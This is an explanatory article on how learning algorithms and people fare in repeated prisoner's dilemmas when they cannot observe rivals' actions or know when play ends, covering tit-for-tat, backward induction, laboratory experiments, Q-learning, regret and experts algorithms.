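# Can learning algorithms cooperate in social dilemmas without seeing rivals' actions or knowing when play ends?

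## What does tit-for-tat need to know?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and it has since become the standard model of a clash between private and common interest. With the payoffs that most of the literature uses, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

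| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rival is the other player, who need not be hostile. If the rival cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A player therefore gets more by defecting whatever the rival does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

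A game with this structure is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse when all act selfishly. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, list overfishing, deforestation and pricing by algorithms among the real cases. Their definition is somewhat wider and includes games in which only the fear that the other player will defect prevents cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma has both that fear and the temptation to cheat, so it is arguably the hardest two-player case. Researchers usually also require two rounds of mutual cooperation to give a player more than one round of exploiting the rival plus one of being exploited. Here the totals are 6 and 5, so the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

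If players who care only about their own payoffs play the game once, they both defect. Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The best-known policy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's previous action. It is a memory-one policy, meaning it depends only on the previous round.

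Tit-for-tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1979 invited researchers to submit programs for playing the repeated game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) give the scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. Matches lasted 200 rounds, so two players who always cooperated would have earned 600 points each, and two who always defected would have earned 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, came first with an average of 504. It also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists, according to *Citation Classic Commentary* (Axelrod, 1992).

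Axelrod's explanation was that tit-for-tat is "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It never defects first, it answers a defection at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the rival does, and a rival can easily work out how it behaves. The payoffs show why retaliation works. A rival that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, compared with 3 and 3 for steady cooperation. A rival that defects permanently gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round.

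Tit-for-tat's two tournament wins prove less than many readers have assumed. Tit-for-tat can never outscore the player it faces, so when Rapoport and colleagues ranked the first tournament by matches won, it came last. They also split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with a final between the group winners, in all 756,756 possible ways. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments and the original runner-up won 30%. The second win is stronger evidence. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat finished first in about 63% of the replays. It is a good policy among cooperative players and a useful benchmark, but it is hardly optimal.

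### Three things its user takes for granted

In the old tournament code, tit-for-tat used only one of the six numbers that the software passed to every program each turn. It returned the rival's last move unchanged and ignored the turn number, the two running scores, a random number and its own last move. The rival's move was always reported correctly and already coded as 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, so tit-for-tat didn't have to work out what the rival had done.

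Tit-for-tat quickly suffers when players make or read moves incorrectly. If one of two cooperating copies defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperating. The two then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3 until another accident intervenes. Misreading a rival's move has the same effect. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of all moves, the average rate of cooperation across the field fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. One of the programs that overtook it was a more elaborate variant with a mechanism for breaking out of alternating defections.

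Knowing which actions count as cooperative matters just as much, and in most situations nobody labels them. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used a game called Coins, in which two players move around a grid of 25 squares. Any coin gives 1 point to the player who picks it up, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from the other player. Cooperation means leaving those coins alone, and a single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection. One rule they tried compared each of the rival's moves with the move its own cooperative policy would have made, and defected for the rest of the game after the first difference. Because this rule treated harmless differences in style as defection, two players using it averaged only 2 points each, no better than two committed defectors.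 Two unconditional cooperators averaged 68.

Finally, retaliation deters a rival only if the rival expects to keep playing. Axelrod called this prospect of further play the "shadow of the future", and it has to be long enough for retaliation to work. Tit-for-tat does not count rounds, but whether it is worth using depends on the horizon, meaning how many rounds will follow or how likely another round is. A rival that knows which round is the last can defect in it without facing retaliation. Entrants to Axelrod's first tournament knew that matches would last 200 rounds, but in the second he did not tell them the lengths.

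### What an algorithm may know

A learning algorithm has no fixed policy. It revises its policy in the light of experience, and the experience available to it can be rich or very poor. The relevant kinds of information are these:

| Information | What it amounts to in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Own payoffs | The number received after each round, such as 3 |
| Own payoff table | Knowing that the four outcomes pay 3, 0, 5 and 1 before having tried them |
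| Rival's actions | Whether the rival cooperated or defected in each past round |
| Rival's payoffs | What the rival earned, or its whole payoff table |
| Rival's policy or parameters | The rival's probability of cooperating in each situation, or the numbers inside its program that fix this probability |
| Rival's learning rule | How the rival will change its policy after the rounds now in play |
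| Horizon | The number of rounds, or the probability that another follows |

A player can see its rival's actions without knowing the rival's policy. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator act identically until someone defects, so ten rounds of mutual cooperation don't show how the rival would respond to a defection.

A player has the least information under payoff-only feedback, where it sees only its own actions and payoffs. Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich wrote *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* with electricity markets and other large networks in mind, where automated traders meet repeatedly without observing one another. They reviewed 15 published algorithms and marked five as able to run under these conditions, plus some versions of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Tit-for-tat was not among them. They say a policy meant to teach the rival something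 typically needs to see the rival's actions and payoffs. Even a cautious policy that maximises its worst-case payoff needs the player's own payoff table, which the player cannot build if the rival's actions stay hidden.

Learning algorithms cannot be ranked in a single line from least to most informed, because they use different kinds of information. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what each algorithm in a tournament used during play, in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Several of them practise opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own behaviour to steer what the rival learns. One of these, M-FOS, never reads the rival's actions, but it receives the rival's complete policy after every match. Another, LOLA-OM, estimates the policy from observed actions, but also needs both players' payoff tables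 and an assumption about how the rival learns. DUOS, the paper's new algorithm, does not need the rival's policy, payoffs or learning rule, but it still reads the rival's actions and its own payoff table. Even the naive learner, which improves its own payoff as if the rival's policy were fixed, is given that policy. A claim that an algorithm works "without access to the rival's policy" therefore does not settle most of the entries in the table above.

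Much also depends on when an algorithm gets its information. DUOS trained beforehand in simulation against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed policies, using exact payoffs calculated from both players' policies. Full information in training may let an algorithm manage with little information during play.

### Reading the rival's action off a payoff

In the game as described so far, hiding the rival's actions hides very little. A player knows what it did and what it received, and each combination fits only one action by the rival:

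| Own action | Payoff received | Rival must have |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | cooperated |
| Cooperate | 0 | defected |
| Defect | 5 | cooperated |
| Defect | 1 | defected |

Since all four payoffs differ, a player could work out its rival's last action from its own payoff alone. If it also knows its own last action, the payoffs only need to differ within each action, 3 from 0 if it cooperated and 5 from 1 if it defected. Crandall and colleagues built an algorithm that remembers its own last action and payoff, instead of both players' last actions as an earlier program by Crandall and Goodrich had done.

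To make this inference, the player must know the payoff table or have seen enough outcomes to reconstruct it. To know which of its own actions helps the rival, it also needs to know the rival's payoffs or that the game is symmetric. In some games, the payoff from an action reveals nothing about what the rival did. For example, in one game that Crandall and colleagues used, one of the row player's two actions pays 0 whatever the rival does.

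Noise in the payoffs does more damage, because it can hide defection. Suppose that when a rival defects, the cooperator still receives 3 nine times in ten, but receives −27 one time in ten. The average is 0, as before, so the incentives have not changed. Yet nine defections in ten now look like cooperation, and the probability that five in a row all do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, tested the same kind of payoff in the video game Pong. When one player scored a point, the other lost 2/*p* points with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing. When *p* was low and the game short, defectors could exploit agents that judged their partners only by the payoffs they themselves had received.

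Even without noise, a player with more than one rival may not be able to tell from its payoff who defected. For example, a player might face two rivals at once, choose a single action for both games, and receive the sum of the two payoffs. If it cooperates, it receives 6, 3 or 0. A payoff of 3 means that one rival defected, but not which one, and if the player defects in reply, it also punishes the rival that cooperated. Fatima and colleagues give a related reason why most research stays with two players. In a larger group, the effect of each player's actions is harder to identify, so rewarding and punishing a particular rival works less well.

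A delay between an action and its payoff makes it harder to tell what caused the payoff. In Fishery, another game from Peysakhovich and Lerer, two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across. Young fish, worth 1, appear at random on one side and mature as they swim to the other, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means letting the young fish go. If a player finds no mature fish, the other player may have caught them earlier, while they were young, or few fish may have appeared. The player cannot tell which from one payoff, but might from a long run of them.

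### Three tests

Whatever an algorithm observes, we need a way to judge whether it succeeded. Lerer and Peysakhovich turned the virtues of tit-for-tat into three measurements. In what follows, *u*(X, Y) is the average payoff per round of a player using X against a rival using Y, C is steady cooperation, and D is steady defection.

- Efficient in self-play: *u*(X, X), the payoff when the algorithm meets a copy of itself, should come close to 3.
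- Safe from exploitation: *u*(X, D) − *u*(D, D) compares the algorithm with a defector when both face a defector. It should not fall far below 0.
- Giving the rival a reason to cooperate: *u*(C, X) − *u*(D, X) is what the rival gains by cooperating steadily instead of defecting steadily. It should be above 0.

For three simple policies in a match of 200 rounds the results are:

| Policy | Self-play | Safety | Reason to cooperate |
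|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | −0.005 | 1.98 |

Tit-for-tat loses only one point to a defector, in the opening round, so its average loss per round shrinks as the match gets longer. Over *n* rounds, its safety score is −1/*n* and its score for giving the rival a reason to cooperate is 2 − 4/*n*. In a one-round match, it is the same as unconditional cooperation. In a two-round match, the rival does equally well by always cooperating or always defecting, and in longer matches it does better by always cooperating.

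The tests are fairly coarse. The safety score uses a rival that always defects, but a rival that learns may find a subtler way to cheat, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new learners against some of their policies to see what they would discover. An algorithm can also score well on the third test while exploiting its rival to some degree. For example, a program that defects in every third round against a steady cooperator earns about 3.67 points a round on average, while the cooperator earns 2. If the program always defects against a rival that always defects, that rival earns only 1, so cooperating is still better for the rival and the program passes.

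## Does cooperation depend on knowing when play will end?

Suppose two players know that their match will last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates throughout earns 30 points, and a player who cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32, because no round remains for retaliation. If both players see this, both defect in the tenth round. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then change the tenth, so cooperating in the ninth brings no later reward and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, leaves two fully rational players with 10 points each instead of 30.

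More elaborate policies don't help. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. When the number of rounds is known, every Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma leads to defection in every round, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a discussion paper by game theorist Abraham Neyman. Players who know only that a match can't last longer than, say, 17 rounds face the same problem, since both would defect in a 17th round if they reached it.

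The argument relies on strong assumptions about what the players know. To defect in the tenth round, a player only has to understand its own payoffs. To defect in the ninth by this reasoning, it must also know that its rival is selfish and rational enough to defect in the tenth. To defect in the eighth, it must also know that the rival knows the same about it. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) point out in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* that the number of these layers of knowledge grows in step with the number of rounds. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit.

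*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) raises a further objection to backward induction, which rules out cooperation in the first round. A rival that cooperates in that round evidently does not reason this way, so the player may do better by cooperating for a while. Against tit-for-tat, a player who sticks to backward induction earns 14 points over ten rounds, when it could have earned 32.

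### When another round may always follow

Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply without one. In the usual model, play continues after each round with the same probability *d*, so a match lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average. Whether players can sustain cooperation then depends on *d* and on how they punish a defection.

Under permanent retaliation, a player cooperates until its rival defects and then defects for the rest of the match. A rival that always cooperates can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A rival that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). After multiplying both totals by 1 − *d*, cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, or when *d* is at least 1/2.

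Tit-for-tat deters permanent defection at the same value of *d*, but a rival can also defect once and then return to cooperating. Over those two rounds, the rival gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3*d*, so *d* must be at least 2/3 to deter this. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a longer expected match than permanent retaliation does, three rounds on average instead of two.

Both thresholds are low, but they apply only if the rival cooperates until the player defects and then retaliates. Against a rival that always defects, cooperating earns one point less per round than defecting, whatever *d* is. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium even when the match is almost certain to continue.

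### When the players almost know the end

Cooperation does not require an open-ended match. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that it can also survive in a match of finite length if the players fall very slightly short of common knowledge of that length. His theorem has three conditions:

- The players are always certain of the length, *T*, to within a fixed number of rounds either way.
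- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, they know *T* exactly. This knowledge is also mutual to order ε*T*, meaning that "both know that both know" holds for ε*T* layers.
- The actual length differs from its average by an exponentially small amount, which shrinks extremely fast as the match gets longer.

For example, in a match of 1,000 rounds with ε = 1%, the players know the exact length with 99% probability. Their knowledge of each other's knowledge is about ten layers deep, but backward induction from the last round to the first needs about a thousand layers.

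Under these conditions, equilibrium play can come close to any possible average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that includes 3 points each per round. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, so players would have good reason to carry out their threats if a rival tested them. However, the theorem does not imply that players will find such an equilibrium, and constant defection is still an equilibrium too.

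Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007), in *Time to Defect*, tested people under a related kind of uncertainty. Each player received a private number, and the larger of the two numbers was the true length of the match. Players knew only that the rival's number was equally likely to be higher or lower than their own by a fixed amount. If that amount is five, a player who sees 15 cannot tell whether the rival saw 10 or 20, and a rival who saw 20 cannot rule out 25. Both know that the match will end, but no particular last round is common knowledge. Defecting throughout is an equilibrium of this game, and so is cooperating up to the last round that one's own number indicates. Many participants kept cooperating even past that round.

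### How people respond to different endings

In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) directly compared rules for ending play. They had 80 students play a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, with ten pairs under each rule. Mutual cooperation paid each player 800 and mutual defection 350, while a lone defector received 1,000 and a lone cooperator 50.

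| What the students knew about the end | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| The match lasts 22 rounds | 41.8% |
| The match lasts at least 22 rounds | 51.1% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 1/6 chance of continuing | 60.0% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 5/6 chance of continuing | 61.3% |

With these payoffs, permanent retaliation deters defection when the probability of another round is above 4/13, or about 0.31. In theory, then, a probability of 5/6 should permit cooperation and 1/6 should not, yet the students cooperated equally often under both. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of no effect, because there were just ten pairs per rule and they varied widely. One pair made a single cooperative choice out of 44, and several made 43 or 44. When students knew when play would end, cooperation fell significantly in the last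 three rounds.

In a later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (2011), Normann and Wallace add that matches with a longer expected length produced more cooperation. They also suggest that people may need to play several matches before backward induction has any effect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) gave participants more opportunity to learn and compared random endings with matches of fixed length. He found that the prospect of further play significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour.

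Experience also explains much of the disagreement among studies with a known last round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed data from five experiments in which 340 people played a series of matches against changing partners. As participants gained experience, average cooperation rose in every treatment with matches longer than eight rounds and fell in every treatment with shorter ones. Over time, people settled on a plan of cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a certain round and defecting from then on. Once they had adopted this plan, they defected a little earlier from match to match. Backward induction predicts a change in this direction, but it was so slow that, in simulations based on their behaviour, some cooperation could survive even after a great deal of experience.

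People cooperate more in long matches, and Embrey and colleagues found that this is better explained by the larger gain from cooperating than by the difficulty of reasoning back through so many rounds. With the payoffs used here, ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn a player 20 points more than ten rounds of mutual defection, while two rounds earn only 4 more. A player who tries cooperating once against someone who always defects loses one point in either case. When the researchers varied the length but held this trade-off constant, people cooperated about equally often in the first round.

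Hiding the last round from players may prevent a late drop in cooperation without raising cooperation overall. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues let 384 participants choose whether to learn the length of their match, which could be 7 to 17 rounds, and about 22% chose not to. When both players in a pair knew the length, cooperation fell from 38% in the second-last round to 14% in the last. When neither knew, it fell from 33% to 30%. However, uninformed pairs seemed to cooperate less in the middle of the match, perhaps because any round might have been the last, and over whole matches their cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly from those of informed pairs. There were few uninformed pairs, and some of their players had chosen not to know the length, so they may also have been different sorts of people.

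### Three horizons for a learning algorithm

People can plan for the end of a game, but a learning algorithm can do so only if its designer has provided for it. For a learning algorithm, "horizon" can refer to three different quantities: the length of the game, the discount factor the algorithm uses, and the number of rounds it needs before it cooperates.

Knowing the length of the game matters only if the policy can depend on the round number. A learner with a memory-one policy cannot treat the tenth round differently from the fifth. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, it earns 30 points by always cooperating, while any deterministic memory-one policy that ever defects earns 29 or less. The learner cannot earn 32 by defecting only in the last round. It may therefore cooperate in a match of fixed length, where two fully rational players would defect throughout.

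In simulations, learning algorithms can cooperate even when play has a fixed last round. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, ran pairs of Q-learners for exactly 200 million rounds. A Q-learner estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Here the situation consisted only of what both players had done in the previous round. Under some payoffs, the learners spent most of their time on cooperative policies.

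If a learner can observe the round number, it can discover by trial and error that defecting in the last round brings a higher reward, and then that the same is true one round earlier. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023), which deals with learning agents in a climate cooperation game, suggests drawing the length of each game at random to avoid this. Language models can read how long the game will last, and some of those in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) went from cooperating in more than 54% of cases in round nine to never cooperating in round ten.

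The discount factor is the weight that an algorithm gives to a payoff one round later. With a factor of 0.9, 3 points count as 2.7 if they come in the next round and 2.43 if they come in the round after that. The sums are the same as for a match that continues with probability 0.9 after each round, so the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 also apply to discount factors. But the designer chooses the discount factor, and it may not match the real game's length. An algorithm with a factor of 0 ignores later rounds even if the match lasts a million rounds, while one with a factor of 0.95 may still give weight to future payoffs in the last round.

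People also treat discounting and expected length differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same discount rate in the laboratory, and participants defected more when they could expect a longer interaction.

A high discount factor makes cooperation possible for a learner, but often isn't enough to produce it. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of memory-one learners in matches that had a 5% chance of stopping after each round, so *d* was 0.95, far above both thresholds. The pairs learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperating the better action whatever the rival did, and a game with those payoffs is no longer a social dilemma.

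Part of the difficulty is that the classical thresholds concern policies that learners rarely keep. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out which memory-one policies are stable when two Q-learners play a donation game, in which a player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Tit-for-tat is not among them, because its user can do better by forgiving. With the payoffs used here, a player who retaliates after a rival's single defection, as tit-for-tat prescribes, starts an alternation of 5 and 0, worth 5/(1 − *d*²), whereas a player who forgives returns to mutual cooperation, worth 3/(1 − *d*). Forgiving is better whenever *d* is above 2/3, which is exactly the range where tit-for-tat deters defection. A learner whose estimates reflect this drifts towards unconditional cooperation.

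Geng and colleagues found two stable cooperative policies. Permanent retaliation requires a discount factor above *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the benefit, but it can become unstable when learners weight future payoffs heavily and rarely experiment. Win-stay, lose-shift is more robust. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. This policy requires a discount factor above *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is 1/2 if the benefit is three times the cost.

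With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discount factor is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to sustain cooperation. A player who defects once against it gets 5, then 1 while both defect, and then 3 again as both return to cooperation. Steady cooperation is better only if 3 + 3*d* is greater than 5 + *d*, which requires *d* to exceed 1. Meylahn and Schäfer set a stricter test, because their learners never stop experimenting and can leave any policy by chance. This happens when random fluctuations reverse the order of a learner's two estimates, so the test is whether the narrowest gap between estimates is wider under win-stay, lose-shift than under constant defection. For the payoffs used here, that would require a discount factor of 1.5, even without experimentation. Their formula agreed well with simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. Permanent retaliation, the one policy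 that could still support cooperation here, hardly ever appeared in those simulations.

Patience does help where the payoffs are more favourable. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports that, in simulations of Q-learners on a grid, the discount factor (how much learners value future payoffs) affected cooperation more than the learning rate (how strongly each new payoff changes an estimate).

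Finally, an algorithm needs time to learn. Suppose two learners defect for their first 10,000 rounds and cooperate from then on. In a match of 100,000 rounds, each averages 2.8 points a round, close to the 3 it would get if both always cooperated. In a match of 200 rounds, the length Axelrod used, each averages 1 and plays exactly as if it were programmed always to defect. If the players were shops that set a price once a day, the first 10,000 rounds would take more than 27 years. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which studies algorithms that set prices, says that Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma may cooperate only after "many lifetimes".

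Many of the encouraging results come from very long runs. Crandall and colleagues' tournaments lasted 300,000 rounds, and Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations lasted 200 million, which would take more than six years at one round per second. Even that was too short for some settings, where the share of time spent cooperating still depended on the learners' starting estimates. Raising the discount factor, δ, makes a learner more patient, so cooperation is worth more to it, but its behaviour may also take longer to settle because the variance of a Q-learner's estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). The variance is three times as large at 0.85 as at 0.55, which is partly why Meylahn and Schäfer went no higher than 0.85 in their main simulations.

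An algorithm that tries to steer its rival's learning depends on how often the rival updates its policy, because the rival's behaviour changes only when it updates. Lee and colleagues accounted for this when training DUOS by scoring it on its average payoff over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, with one update after each match, and weighting the four averages equally. The early updates count in all four averages, so each of the first ten carries about 16 times the weight of any update after the fiftieth. This training favours a learning rule that reaches good payoffs within a few matches over one that takes longer to reach them.

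## Why do ordinary learning algorithms usually end up defecting?

A good chance of another round makes mutual cooperation stable, but two learners still have to find it. Most standard algorithms move away from it, as a very small example shows. Take two players without memory. In every round, the first cooperates with probability *p* and its rival with probability *q*. The first player's average payoff is

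3*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + 1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*.

A gradient learner changes its policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Here it can change only *p*, its probability of cooperating. The slope of its payoff in *p* is −(1 + *q*), which lies between −1 and −2 whatever the rival does, so every step lowers *p*.

Suppose both players start with a 90% probability of cooperating and each step is a tenth of the slope. The probability falls to 71%, 54%, 39%, 25%, 12% and 1%, and the seventh step takes it to zero. Each player's payoff drops from 2.89 to 1. Each step would have raised the learner's payoff if the rival's probability had stayed the same, but the rival was also cooperating less. When both players cooperate with probability *p*, each receives 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises with *p* to 3 at *p* = 1.

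The same expression gives the long-run payoff against tit-for-tat, which cooperates as often as the player did one round earlier, so *q* equals *p*. A learner that treats *q* as fixed still calculates a slope of −(1 + *q*) and stops cooperating. If it instead tried a slightly higher *p* for a few hundred rounds and compared its average payoffs, it would find that cooperating more raises its average payoff. The learner needs its payoff table and the rival's rate of cooperation to calculate the slope, but only its own payoffs and enough rounds to run the trial.

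### Memory helps if the rival already reciprocates

A player that remembers the previous round can reward cooperation and punish defection, which gives it a way to avoid mutual defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies gradient learners whose policies consist of two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the rival cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after the rival defected. The first minus the second is the player's reciprocity, *r*. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always cooperating or always defecting, because neither of those responds to the rival.

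Their learners play the donation game, where *c* is again the cost of cooperating and *b* the benefit to the rival. The rival's reciprocity, *r*, is how much more likely it is to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. If a player cooperates in 10 more rounds out of 100, its rival cooperates in about 10*r* more. The player loses 10*c* and gains about 10*br*, so extra cooperation raises its payoff only if *r* exceeds *c*/*b*. When the benefit is twice the cost, *r* must exceed 0.5, or 50 percentage points. Only one in eight random policies meets this condition.

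Against any other rival, the learner lowers both of its probabilities of cooperating. As they approach zero, the learner stops reciprocating, and the rival loses any reason it had to cooperate.

Simulations of two selfish learners support this. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated learners that try small random changes to their memory-one policies and keep a change only if it raises their own payoff. They started 100,000 pairs from random policies in a donation game with a benefit of twice the cost, and ran each pair until neither player had accepted a change in 10,000 attempts. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the vast majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started from mutual defection never left it, even when the researchers raised the benefit. The learners had plenty of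 information, since each comparison used the exact payoff the new policy would earn against the rival's current one.

Selfish learners can do better in a large population. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that gradient learners that meet many others briefly can learn to cooperate where learners in fixed pairs typically fail. Wolfe and Plotkin had 2,500 learners play everyone in the population and then all update at once. When every learner had the same learning rate, 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, a policy that nearly always repays cooperation and, in this game, forgives about half of all defections.

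Slow learners made the difference. At first, every player stops forgiving defection, because many of the random starting policies reciprocate too little. The outcome then depends on how many players still reciprocate cooperation. Fast learners have often stopped by then, but slow learners have hardly changed their policies, and there may be enough of them to make cooperation profitable for the rest. A single pair of players has no such group to rely on. The model also gives every learner the exact slope of its payoff against the whole population, which a real player would have to estimate from noisy experience.

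### Regret and the rival's reaction

Many learning algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee about regret. A player's regret after a match is how much more the best single strategy would have earned than the player did, if the rival had made exactly the same moves. An algorithm minimises regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever moves the rival makes.

A standard way to achieve this is to keep a running score for each strategy and choose high-scoring strategies exponentially more often. Suppose the strategies are "always cooperate" and "always defect". Each strategy's score is the total it would have earned against the rival's past moves, and the player chooses between them with weights e^(0.1 × score). Defection earns at least one point more than cooperation every round, so after 50 rounds its weight is at least e⁵, or 148, times as large, and the player cooperates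 less than 0.7% of the time.

No cleverer weighting can avoid this, because every cooperative act adds at least 1 point to the player's regret for not having always defected. If average regret is to vanish, cooperation has to vanish with it, even against tit-for-tat. (A learner that merely settles for a good enough payoff does not make this comparison.)

Regret gives absurd results in a 100-round match against tit-for-tat. A player that always cooperates earns 300 points, but its regret is 200 because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. A player that always defects earns 104 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, yet its regret is zero.

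Policy regret corrects this by letting the rival react. It compares what the player earned with what another strategy would have earned if the player had used it from the start:

| Policy against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Points | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Here the two measures rank the same two strategies in opposite order, and policy regret favours the one that earns more.

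It is much harder to minimise, though. A player that knows its payoff table and sees the rival's move can work out after every round what payoff the other action would have given, but not how the rival would then have behaved over the next 50 rounds. To find out, it has to try the other strategy, and some rivals will punish that permanently.

### Judging a strategy over a longer stretch

De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, proposed an algorithm that does try strategies out. They call each available strategy an expert, although it may be as simple as "always defect". Their Strategic Experts Algorithm divides the match into phases and follows a single expert throughout each phase:

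1. In phase *i*, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/*i*. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest average payoff so far.
2. It follows that expert for one round the first time, two rounds the second time, three the third time, and so on.
3. It then updates the expert's average, which covers all the rounds in which it has followed that expert.

Earlier experts algorithms could switch experts after every round. Many of them also credited an expert with payoffs it would have earned against the rival's past moves, even though the rival had made those moves in response to different play. The new algorithm counts only payoffs an expert actually earned.

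The growing phases matter because tit-for-tat takes one round to react, which distorts the first payoff after a switch. The average payoff in the phase after each switch is:

| Rounds in the phase | Switch to cooperation | Switch to defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

An algorithm that compares payoffs from single rounds defects, because defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 0. Over phases of four or more rounds, cooperating earns more, and the results from these longer phases eventually outweigh the misleading early ones.

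De Farias and Megiddo proved two guarantees. One is that, against any rival, the algorithm earns in the long run at least as much per round as each expert earned in the rounds when the algorithm followed that expert. An expert might have done badly only because other experts had already provoked the rival, so this guarantee is weaker than it may sound.

Their other guarantee is that the algorithm earns at least as much as the best expert would have earned if the player had followed it from the beginning. This requires a "flexible" rival, meaning that each expert's average payoff over a long stretch approaches the same value reasonably fast, whatever happened beforehand. Tit-for-tat is flexible in this sense when the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect", which average 3 and 1 a round in the long run regardless of the past. The algorithm therefore ends up averaging 3.

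A rival that retaliates permanently is not flexible. Cooperation earns the player 3 a round until its first defection and nothing afterwards, so trying "always defect" even once permanently ends the payoff from cooperating. The paper's example uses matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The rival chooses at random at first, but plays badly ever after if the player opens with a certain secret sequence of heads and tails. No algorithm can be sure of finding the sequence on its only attempt, so some assumption about the rival is unavoidable.

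Whether a rival is flexible also depends on which experts the player has. If the player adds tit-for-tat to its list, a rival that also plays tit-for-tat is no longer flexible. Two copies of tit-for-tat keep cooperating if both cooperated in the last round, earning 3 each per round. They keep defecting if both defected, earning 1, and otherwise take turns defecting, averaging 2.5. Occasional random errors by both players would restore flexibility, because they keep moving the pair from one pattern to another.

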